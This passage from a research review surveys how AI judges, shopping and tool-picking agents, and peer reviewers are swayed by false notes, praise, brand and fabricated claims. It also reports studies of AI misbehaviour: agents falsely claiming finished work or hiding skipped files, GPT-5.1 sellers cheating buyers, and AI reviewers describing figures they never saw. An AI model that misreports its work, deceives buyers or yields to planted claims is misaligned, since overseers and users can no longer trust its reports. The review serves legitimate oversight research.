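For Dutta and Moharir's judges, the left side is 0.32 × 0.54, or about 0.17, and the right side is 0.68 × 0.45, or about 0.31. Challenging every verdict would lower their accuracy from 68% to about 55%. For accuracy to stay at 68%, these judges would have to be about 2.1 times as likely to yield to a correct challenge as to a mistaken one. The required ratio rises with a judge's initial accuracy and is 9 for a judge that starts at 90%.

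The effect of challenges also depends on who makes them. With the same judges, challenges would improve accuracy if challengers disputed wrong verdicts more than 1.8 times as often as right ones. Honest reviewers who challenge only mistakes they have spotted might reach that ratio. But a seller who gains from a better rating has a reason to challenge every bad rating, including those that are deserved.

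We can't apply the test directly to the legal cases because they have no agreed right answers. But if each case does have a better side, random assignment would give that side to the stronger advocate about half the time. To win 90% of all its cases, that advocate would have to win at least 80% of those in which it had the worse side, even if it won all the others. It is hard to defend such a high rate, under a judge like DeepSeek-chat, as openness to good arguments.

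### Judges that can check the record

A judge with access to the record can still be misled by false claims. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the work of AI agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS 120B. They added a false note to the judge's instructions saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

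In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the agent anyway. Between 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes followed this pattern, in which the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These judges also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, though that may be because harder cases take longer to investigate.

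In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note saying that the work contained a certain kind of error affected the judge much more than a note asking it to check for one. A confident statement also had more effect than a tentative one. People who pass information to an AI judge could therefore reduce the bias by telling it what to check and leaving out their own conclusion.

Brown and colleagues also tried simple defenses against such notes. These prevented only some of the harmful changes and also made the judges ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake.

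## Praise and quality claims for products and tools

A judge could in principle look up a citation or a test result, but plain praise contains nothing to look up. If a provider calls its own weather service excellent, no record could prove the provider wrong, so the judge can only decide how much weight to give a sentence that anyone can write. AI agents often encounter such praise because they choose products for shoppers and software tools for their own use.

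### Praise in tool listings

Agents often find tools in registries, which are public directories where each provider describes its own tool. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether praise in these descriptions changes which tool an agent picks. In each trial, a model received one request and two listings and had to call exactly one tool. Both listings gave the same account of what the tool does, and Wang added praise or a specification to one. Neutral filler kept the listings about equally long, and each pair appeared in both orders. None of the praise contained numbers or named a capability.

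The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows how much each addition raised a tool's share of the picks, in percentage points.

| Added to one of two equivalent listings | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | 31 | 39 |
| Claim of popularity | 18 | 16 |
| Endorsement by unnamed experts | 7 | 24 |
| Promise of good outcomes | 6 | 4 |
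| All four kinds of praise | 44 | 43 |
| Checkable specification | 28 | 40 |

When a tool had all four kinds of praise, nano picked it 96% of the time, up from 53%, and mini picked it 90% of the time, up from 47%. After Wang corrected for the number of tests, nano's responses to endorsements and promised outcomes could have been due to chance.

The specification was a technical detail, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. It did about as well as a single superlative, and for nano it did clearly worse than the four kinds of praise together. The models could check neither the specification nor the praise, but a specification should be somewhat better evidence, because someone else could catch a provider that publishes a false figure, which isn't a risk when it merely calls its tool excellent. The models gave the specification no extra weight, perhaps partly because many requests, such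 as one for tomorrow's weather in Paris, don't depend on the exact resolution.

An earlier, exploratory experiment covered five models, including DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five preferred sales copy to a neutral description of the same tool, from 68% of the time for Claude to 95% for DeepSeek. These percentages are less reliable because the sales copy was longer and hinted at capabilities, and because Wang had chosen subject areas where earlier runs showed large effects. Claude did not respond to any one kind of praise used alone.

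Wang registered the hypotheses and analysis for the main experiments before collecting the data, but calls the results provisional because independent raters had not finished checking that the praise contained no factual claims. Because of budget limits, Wang tested mini on only three of the 11 subject areas in the praise experiment. In three further areas that Wang had held back, the four kinds of praise together still raised picks by 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind had a statistically significant effect in those areas, but this smaller test could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points, depending on the model and the kind of praise.

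It is less clear that the models did anything wrong. The two tools were equivalent, so picking the praised one did not harm the user, and the model had to pick one. If good tools are even slightly more likely than bad ones to be praised, an agent looking for the best tool should pick the praised one every time. Praise can therefore decide every choice between equivalent tools even if the model gives it very little weight. Measuring that weight requires a test in which the praised tool is worse in some way that matters.

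### Praise for a tool that cannot do the job

Wang gave the praise to a tool that could not carry out the request. Sometimes the tool covered the wrong region or language, such as a US-only weather service for a question about Nairobi. Neither model ever picked such a tool, with or without praise. In other cases the tool had a numerical limit too small for the task. Nano picked these tools 16% of the time without praise and 51% with all four kinds of praise, while Mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%.

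Some numerical limits caused far more trouble than others. The table shows how often nano picked the inadequate tool in four kinds of task.

| What the user needed | Limits of the two tools | Wrong picks without praise | Wrong picks with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| To handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB and 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| 15 search results | 5 and 20 | 8% | 68% |
| To invite 40 people | 5 and 100 | 5% | 35% |
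| To email 120 people | 3 and 500 | 0% | 20% |

Nano did worst where it had to convert units or where the shortfall was small. Web search was also the only task in which praise led mini to pick the inadequate tool, which it did in 43% of trials. Praise may work here because the model does not detect the difference between the tools, so it chooses as it would between equally good ones. Wang separated numerical limits from the others only after seeing the data, and there were too few tasks to establish the cause. In the areas held back for the final test, praise raised nano's wrong picks from 5% to 31%, while mini made none.

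List order had its largest effects when little else distinguished the listings. When the two listings were identical, both models picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. When a regional or language limit determined the choice, order made no difference. In the exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead picked the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time. Praise could outweigh position for nano, which picked a praised tool listed second 98% of the time and an unpraised tool listed first 76% of the time.

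### Brand as a fallback

A familiar brand has the same kind of effect. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When all ten had the same price, rating, reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand was clearly better, they chose the real one less than 5% of the time.

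Chu and Hou estimate that an unknown brand needs only 0.075 more stars, or a price about 7% lower, to win half the time. This is an average across models, which differed widely. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the unknown brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude.

Over 14,395 trials, ratings, price and reviews together explained 82.4% of the variance in how the models ranked products. Position in the list explained 6.5%, and brand 1.2%. Brand's small share is compatible with one brand winning 670 times out of 670, and with praise moving Wang's models by 43 points, because the share of variance that a factor explains depends on how much everything else varies. If the products in every trial had been identical apart from brand, brand would have explained nearly all the variance. Chu and Hou's trials also included products of clearly high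 and clearly low quality, which the models could rank without using the brand. Brand mattered most for products of middling quality, where the listed information didn't determine the choice.

Both findings can hold because brand and praise decide a choice when the model detects no other difference between the options, but lose most of their influence when it detects a clear one. But Nano often failed to act on the difference between 5 MB and 2 GB, so praise could still lead it to a tool that would not work.

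In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of a made-up recommendation on GPT-4o depends on how much better the best option is. They gave GPT-4o sets of job applicants in which the best one met all three requirements. When the others each met two, a made-up recommendation for one of them lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5%. When the others each met only one, the recommendation had no effect and accuracy stayed near 99%, so a test using only these easier sets would have missed the problem.

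In each case in the shopping test, one product met every requirement and the others missed one. Claiming high sales for one of the weaker products lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 62.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 86% to 66.5% for GPT-4o, and from 89.5% to 71% for DeepSeek-R1. Choosing that product was clearly a mistake, even though popularity can be a sign of quality, because it lacked a feature the shopper had asked for. Urgent sales language had a large effect only on GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell by 18 points. Smaller drops in this study mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy ranged from 72% to 94% across the shopping tests even before any claim was added.

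An unknown name does not always count against a company. ConsumerAffairs, a consumer information site, describes a 2026 test by Fractl, a digital marketing agency with a commercial interest in how AI models recommend brands. Fractl placed an invented company among five real ones in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and only Claude Fable 5, the newest, consistently left it out as unverifiable. This result is compatible with Chu and Hou's, because the models they tested had to name a single product, while a model that can recommend several companies may include an unknown one without preferring it.

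### What a cue is worth in money

How often a model chooses the product with a given cue is a poor measure of the cue's strength, because even a weak cue can decide nearly every choice between equal products. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured strength in money instead. They showed models two closely matched products, added a sentence to one as the cue, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point measures the sentence's strength.

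Measuring how large a price increase cancels a sentence's effect can separate sentences that look equally strong when prices are equal. In a simple model, a sentence adds some amount to the log-odds that the agent picks a product, and every 1% added to the price subtracts 2. At equal prices, the agent picks a product with a sentence that adds 4 98% of the time, and a 2% higher price cancels the effect. With a sentence that adds 26, more than six times as much, the agent picks the product practically 100% of the time, and it takes a 13% higher price to cancel the effect.

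The results for GPT-4o choosing headphones follow this pattern, with one exception.

| Difference in the description | Chosen at equal price | Extra price that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of more than 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Claim that stock is running low | 95% | 1.6% |
| Return rate stated as buyers who keep it | 72% | 22.3% |

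The last row is an exception. Both products had the same return rate, but one description gave the share of buyers who keep the product and the other gave the share who return it. The favorable wording won less often than a claim of low stock but could offset a much higher price, so ranking these cues by how often they win would put them in the wrong order.

A claim with no content was worth 1.1%, less than a neutral factual sentence. This is probably the nearest measurement of pure praise, and it suggests that praise can decide between otherwise equal options but is worth little to GPT-4o. The comparison with Wang's results is loose, since the models differ and Wang's combined praise also included popularity and endorsements. Buecheler and colleagues found that those could be worth a great deal, with a recommendation by unnamed experts worth 19.8%. A recommendation from audio experts was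 worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, so GPT-4o did take some account of whether the experts' knowledge was relevant to the product.

An agent can be right to pay more for a popular product, since one that thousands of people have bought may well be better. The researchers treated every added sentence as true, but the model couldn't check the sales figure. A seller who invented it could charge about $17 more for $130 headphones and still be chosen half the time.

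The values vary widely by model. The expert recommendation was worth 14% to Llama 3.3 70B, 8.4% to GPT-4o mini and 1.6% to Claude Sonnet. These figures combine a model's response to the claim with its response to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price gap was 10%, so a claim can appear valuable to it because price has little effect on its choices. The estimates are also imprecise, because each type of product had only six pairs. The value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the headphone pairs.

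Chu and Hou estimated a similar effect for claims of authority, some of which cited invented clinical trials. With the models they tested, such a claim helped a product about as much as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15% discount. Moderate versions let an unknown brand beat the real one 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without them. With pressure to buy quickly or avoid a loss, the unknown brand won only 10–12% of the time. Unlike empty praise, the invented trials could have been checked by a judge with a medical database, but the models had only the product description.

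Stronger claims did not always work better. As the claims of authority went from subtle to moderate to aggressive, the unknown brand's win rate rose from 15% to 69% to 93% with GPT-4o mini. With Claude Sonnet, it rose from 14% to 55%, then fell to 9%. Adding claims of popularity to the moderate version also lowered the brand's win rate with Claude, to 21%. Claude may have treated the longer list of merits as a sign of unreliability, but a seller could respond by making more modest false claims.

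### Shopping pages with more to weigh

Products on real shopping pages differ in many ways at once. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags, then estimated the effect of each on three models' choices. The table shows how each change alone would affect how often a model buys a product it would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

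| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The researchers assigned the tags at random, so "Overall Pick" carried no information in the experiment. Yet the tag offset a price increase of 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini. On a real site, the platform awards this tag and sellers cannot write it themselves, which gives an agent some reason to trust it. That reason disappears if the platform sells the tag or awards it carelessly.

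The agents also overlooked real advantages. When eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. Position could matter more than quality. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised Claude's purchases of it about fivefold. The models preferred different columns, so no page layout would be neutral for all of them.

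Sellers can exploit such preferences without lying. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without changing the product. They gave the model the competitors' market shares and told it not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the most successful one added 23.6 points.

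### Labels, warnings and structured listings

One remedy is to tell the agent when sales copy is sponsored. In Wang's exploratory experiment, adding a "Sponsored" label to a tool's sales copy lowered the rate at which four of the five models picked that tool by 26 to 34 percentage points, but barely affected DeepSeek-V3. Even with the label, all of the models except Claude picked the promoted tool more than half the time. The effect sizes are uncertain because they come from only three subject areas. The label discloses the seller's interest but gives no information about the product, so an agent that always avoided sponsored items would sometimes reject the best one.

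Warnings have had mixed results. A general notice in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners reduced picks of the promoted tool by 12 points for Claude and had no detectable effect on the other four models. When Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to guard against bias and put quality first, the loss of accuracy from a claim of high sales fell from 19.5 to 8.5 points. Some of the difference may be because the partner notice, unlike this warning, didn't tell the model what to do. Telling agents in the mock store to ignore position had little effect.

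The registry can also change what the agent reads. Wang described the same tools using separate labeled fields for function and limit instead of a paragraph. The table shows how often nano picked the tool that could do the job when the difference between tools was numerical.

| Format | No praise | Praise for the inadequate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 84% | 49% |
| Labeled fields | 88% | 75% |

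The fields mainly reduced the harm that praise did. Without praise, they made little difference, so nano could usually compare the numbers even when they were in a paragraph. For mini, the fields alone did not help, but removing the sales text raised correct picks from 87% to 100%. Wang recommends that registries use such fields, keep sales text away from the agent until it has chosen, and randomize the order of listings. Stating limits in the units that users use in their requests would be another easy improvement.

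Providers can still enter false information in the fields, such as a false limit, and Wang did not test whether registries could verify the entries. Hiding praise also discards any information it contained. That loss is probably small for superlatives but larger for an accurate customer count, which a registry could check and show in a separate field.

### Why sellers keep praising

If praise wins choices between equals, every provider has a reason to use it. Wang sets this out as a simple game. Suppose two equivalent tools share all the traffic, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of being picked by κ. If both providers use praise, each gets half the traffic. A provider that stops gets only 1/(κ + 1). Praise is therefore worth paying for as long as it costs less than

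1/2 − 1/(κ + 1)

of the total traffic. Wang estimates κ at about 23 for nano, which makes the limit 46% of all traffic, or 92% of a provider's half. For mini, κ is about 10 and the limit is 82% of a provider's half. Writing a few flattering sentences costs almost nothing by comparison. Yet when both providers do it, neither gains any traffic, and both have paid.

Chu and Hou tested what happens as more sellers adopt the same tactic. They had one real brand with a neutral description compete against nine invented brands with the same specifications, and added claims of authority to some of the invented ones.

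| Invented brands claiming authority | Choices won by the real brand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 9 | 94% |

When only one invented brand made the claim, it took most of the real brand's sales. When all nine made it, the claim no longer distinguished them, and the models went back to the familiar real brand. Invented brands still needed the claim, because once others had adopted it, those without it received no recommendations.

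In this experiment, the models discounted a copied cue without being told that sellers had copied it. They could do so because they saw all ten descriptions together. A judge that scores one product at a time cannot make this comparison, and may give each of the nine full credit for its claim. However, the models did not use the comparison to find a better product. They replaced the copied cue with the brand name, which also gave no information about these particular products.

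### Markets where quality stays hidden

In most of these experiments, a careful agent could have found the right answer on the page. Buyers of credence goods, such as car repairs, however, often cannot tell whether they got what they needed even after paying. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 playing every role. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a large or a small problem, and only the sellers can tell which. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer. A large treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a small treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. A buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6.

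With no rules, a selfish seller earns the most by giving everyone the small treatment and charging the higher of its two prices. The buyer then has a 50% chance of getting the problem solved, and an expected payoff of 5 minus that price. The buyer does better by entering than by staying out only if the higher price is below 3.4. In a single round, the sellers charged much more than that and the buyers stayed out, except when the researchers had told the sellers to maximize the joint payoff.

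The buyers' reasoning is easier to assess when they can see which treatment they received and the seller must charge its listed price, because they can then work out the seller's incentives from the prices. If the small treatment is priced at 3 and the large one at 7, the seller earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal charged about 4 and 7, earning 2 on the small treatment and 1 on the large one, so they had a reason to give everyone the small one. A buyer should have expected a payoff of 5 − 4 = 1 and stayed out, but every buyer entered. Sellers told to maximize their own earnings charged about 5 and 9, which gave them 3 either way, and no buyer entered.

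Both groups of sellers intended to cheat, so the buyers who stayed out were right. But they seem to have based their decision on whether prices were low. Buyers who had considered the sellers' incentives would have been more suspicious of the first group.

Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most buyers entered the market, but sellers kept cheating. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran the same game with people in 2011, so the results can be compared. The table shows how often sellers provided only the small treatment for a large problem, and how much buyers earned per round. The GPT-5.1 sellers had no stated goal.

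| Market | Cheating by people | Cheating by GPT-5.1 | Earnings of human buyers | Earnings of GPT-5.1 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 73% | nearly 100% | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| Buyers can recognize sellers | 64% | 87% | 0.94 | 2.87 |
| Buyers can see the treatment | 53% | 100% | 2.18 | 1.33 |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 2.59 | 2.91 |

Human sellers cheated less when buyers could see the treatment, and even less when buyers could also recognize the sellers. GPT-5.1 sellers cheated almost every time in both cases. GPT-5.1 buyers still earned more than human buyers in three of the four markets, because they paid less. With no rules, for example, they paid an average of 4.66, while human buyers paid 5.35. GPT-5.1 buyers also concentrated on the cheapest offers, so each seller that had any customers served about three of the four buyers, compared with about one and a half in the human markets. Human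 sellers received 1.6 when they had no customers and GPT-5.1 sellers received nothing, which may have affected how the sellers behaved.

Being able to recognize sellers, and so avoid those who had cheated them, helped the buyers in the table but hurt buyers when the researchers told sellers to maximize their own earnings. In that market, with no other rules, the four buyers together earned 55 over the 16 rounds if they could recognize sellers and 160 if they could not. They would have earned about 102 by staying out of the market. Most of them kept buying once prices were low enough, even though their own records showed the losses.

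The sellers' instructions mattered far more than the buyers' vigilance. When the researchers told sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, cheating in the market with no rules fell to about 2%. Telling them to maximize the joint payoff reduced it to 6%, though those sellers charged so little that they lost money. When a rule required sellers to solve the problem, every buyer entered the market, even in a single round.

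*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), an earlier study with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human participants, found that AI buyers and sellers made no successful trades in single-round markets unless sellers had to solve the buyer's problem. All-human markets did much better, because buyers were more trusting and sellers more honest than pure self-interest would predict. When people bought from AI sellers, markets were generally less efficient and sellers earned more at the buyers' expense.

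Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. Many chose to maximize the joint payoff. When buyers could see that choice, they favored these sellers, and the market did better than one with only people. The improvement disappeared when the choice was hidden from buyers.

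## Claims about the quality of research and of an AI's own work

When an AI agent reports on its own work, its log records each step, but the judge often sees only the write-up. Reviewers of research papers have a similar problem, because they rarely have time to repeat the experiments they read about. Both kinds of claims matter more for oversight than product praise does, since developers rely on them to decide which work to accept and which behavior to reward.

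### Fabricated papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers on AI research with invented data, without running any experiments. Each paper used either one of five ways of misleading a reader or all five. Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored each paper, and the researchers averaged the scores.

To turn scores into decisions, the researchers first ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that accepted about 32% of papers. They set a strict cutoff that would accept as close to 32% of the submissions as possible. They also set a looser cutoff at the lowest score for which the conference had accepted at least half of the papers with that score or higher.

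| How the paper misled | Accepted, strict cutoff | Accepted, looser cutoff | Questioned by at least one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated gains | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Selective comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Proof with a hidden flaw | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

Even at the strict cutoff, the fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions to the conference. Combining all five methods made reviewers more suspicious but did not get more papers accepted than exaggerating gains alone.

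The last column counts papers whose reviews raised a concern about integrity. These concerns often had little effect on the score. o3 questioned 38% of the papers with exaggerated gains and gave a third of those an acceptance-level score. Among the papers with elaborate statistics, it gave acceptance-level scores to about half of those it questioned. In three of the six groups, o4-mini questioned fewer than 6% of the papers and gave every paper it questioned an acceptance-level score.

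Jiang and colleagues recommend blocking any paper about which a reviewer raises an integrity concern, unless a senior reviewer overrides the block. This would help, but not enough, because the panel accepted 67% of the papers with exaggerated gains and questioned only 40%. At least about a quarter of these papers would therefore have passed without any reviewer objecting.

On a new set of 50 fabricated and 50 real papers, asking the reviewers to look for fabrication raised the share of papers they questioned from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share they accepted at the strict cutoff from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been correct, because these figures combine real and fabricated papers. The 28% is lower than any acceptance rate in the table, even though half of these papers were real, so the table's rates may depend a good deal on which papers the researchers used.

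Only o3 had much success at telling the two kinds of paper apart. It flagged 82% of the fabricated papers, but also 45% of the real ones. If 2% of a conference's submissions were fabricated, a paper o3 flagged would have less than a 4% chance of being fabricated. The AI reviewers were all 2025 models that read each paper once, without tools. No human reviewers judged the fabricated papers, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better.

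### Ordinary submissions

On real submissions, the AI reviewers' scores did carry some information about which papers people had accepted. People had accepted about 32% of all the papers, but at least half of those that scored above the looser cutoff. A fabricator can exploit a score like this, just as a bad source can copy the cues of a good one. In honest work, impressive results usually come from experiments that someone ran, but a model can make up results without running any.

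Other comparisons with human reviewers are mixed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites studies in which AI reviews correlated only weakly with human judgments, gave inflated scores and failed to separate strong papers from weak ones. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes a more favorable study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviews were better than those of the top human reviewers on some dimensions but had recurring weaknesses. These findings are compatible because a review can make useful points about a paper and still score it too high. AI reviews may therefore be useful to authors who want comments, even if editors should not rely on them for decisions.

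Researchers can test AI reviewers without relying on human opinion by planting errors in papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They compared twelve AI reviewing systems and counted false alarms on clean copies. Their own system retrieves cited papers, checks mathematics with algebra software and runs code to check numbers. These tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. In astrophysics, the system was the best at detecting citation errors. In machine learning, it was statistically indistinguishable from the best single model, probably because models already contain more information about that literature.

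AI reviewers can also misreport what they have read. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models that can read both images and text. The models missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. Supplying the figures slightly raised the scores and reduced error detection. An editor would naturally assume that a reviewer who comments on a figure has looked at it, so these reviews are also unreliable reports of the reviewer's own work.

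### The paper and the record behind it

Some flaws cannot be detected from a paper alone. Suppose a method has no effect, and each experiment has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed anyway. An agent that runs 20 independent experiments has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success, and it can write a paper about that experiment alone. The paper could match, word for word, an honest account of a single lucky experiment, so an evaluator could not tell them apart by reading, but the log would show the other 19 experiments.

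*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested this with papers by "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and write them up. An AI auditor looked for four kinds of methodological flaw, including the selective reporting just described. It performed close to chance when it had only the paper, and much better on all four when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with 53.7% accuracy from the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code. The test set was balanced between flawed and sound work.

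Flaws of this kind may be common in automated research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a 2025 evaluation in which five of twelve experiments failed to run properly and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The sample is tiny, but it gives reviewers little reason to trust such papers by default.

The system that did the work may not detect the flaw either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The numbers may have been accurate, but the conclusion was wrong, and a judge who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect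 the setup.

### False reports of finished work

Coding agents' reports often mislead in a similar way. More than a third of the everyday reports that Yang and colleagues checked contained an unfaithful claim, and about three fifths of those contained more than one. The researchers also classified 339 other unfaithful claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent overstated what the work had achieved. Only 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken or when.

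The overstated claims were often based on real checks. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" after a health check passed, but the check had examined the previous version, which was still running. Another tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

The 4% figure probably understates how often agents invent actions. The collection includes only claims that users objected to, and users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a test that never ran. *AgentSWE*, which compared reports with execution records, found more claims about actions that never happened. Of six unsupported reports on newly built agents, four said that the code worked or that the builder had verified it, although the final version had never run.

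*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which agents from eight model families of 2025 and early 2026 handled requests such as refunds and flight changes. A database recorded whether each agent had done what the customer asked. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended with the agent claiming success and 44% with it acknowledging failure, while the rest were ambiguous. The share of failures that ended in a claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

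If every agent that succeeded also claimed success, only about 7% of the claims of success were false, because most conversations succeeded. A judge that believed every claim would then be about 93% accurate.

In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, false success accounted for 3% of failures, compared with 45% for airlines and 47% for shops. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but telecom was the only such setting and may differ in other ways.

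Obstacles and pressure both produce false reports. When a download failed, some of the 11 agents in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) invented the file's contents, saved them and reported success. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents deceived more often on all three tasks when the instructions pressured them to report success. But agents also make false reports without obstacles or pressure. Smyth and colleagues set file reviews that were feasible and asked agents to say how they had scoped the work. The table shows what some of the models did when they left at least one file unopened.

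| Model | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |

Grok-4.6 seldom made false statements. It misled users mainly by not mentioning gaps in its work, so it would look honest to a judge that checked only explicit statements. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely than less capable ones to disclose gaps they had left.

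A main agent that delegates work must also decide whether to believe its subagents' unverified claims. In a further experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of the review. The agents were more likely to open every file, but they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the runs where the review was still incomplete, depending on the model. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

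### What judges miss in the record

Access to the record helps only if the judge uses it well. Advani gave five AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) the full conversations, including the results of the agents' actions, and asked whether each agent had completed its task. The score is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 50%.

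The best result was 64%, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved when Advani removed the agent's final message. Claude scored 58% with the message included, so the agent's own report seems to have made this judge slightly worse. Supplying the official task requirements gave a score of 63%, which suggests that lack of information about the task was not the main problem.

The judges also rated failed work as less complete when the agent admitted the failure than when it claimed success, in roughly 70% to 82% of comparisons. They seem to have taken confident language as a sign of completion. When a judge is only deciding whether to accept one piece of work, this does no harm if the agent is honest, since the judge rejects work that did fail. It becomes harmful when agents compete for the judge's approval, because an agent that admits failure gets a lower score than one that hides it.

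A simple classifier that counted words and phrases in the final messages scored about 83% on new tasks. But it had learned the vocabulary of particular businesses, and its score fell to about 67% when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse. In a small test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident tone changed about 20% to 25% of the judges' and classifiers' verdicts.

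Advani also reports that when each flagged a tenth of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes in its set by flagging a tenth of the conversations.

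A second test, on the AppWorld benchmark, has a different flaw. Advani asked judges whether agents had completed their tasks, then scored the judges on how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. The task was incomplete in both cases, so a judge that correctly answered "no" every time would have scored 50%. The reported best score of 54% is therefore not evidence of poor judgment.

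Newer judges do better when told what to look for. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common kinds of unfaithful claim along with the agents' records, it missed far fewer of them. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. GPT-6 Astra noticed the mismatch when it had the list of common errors, but found nothing clearly wrong without it. The model also became too demanding in places when given the list. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because no later step confirmed this, although the installation normally creates that file.

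These studies used different tasks and judges, so their figures do not show how much reading a report, reading the log and running the tests each help a judge. The audit of AI-written papers comes closest to separating these effects, because the same kind of auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with its records.

### Models judging their own output

An AI judge may favor work because it produced that work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and sometimes increased it.

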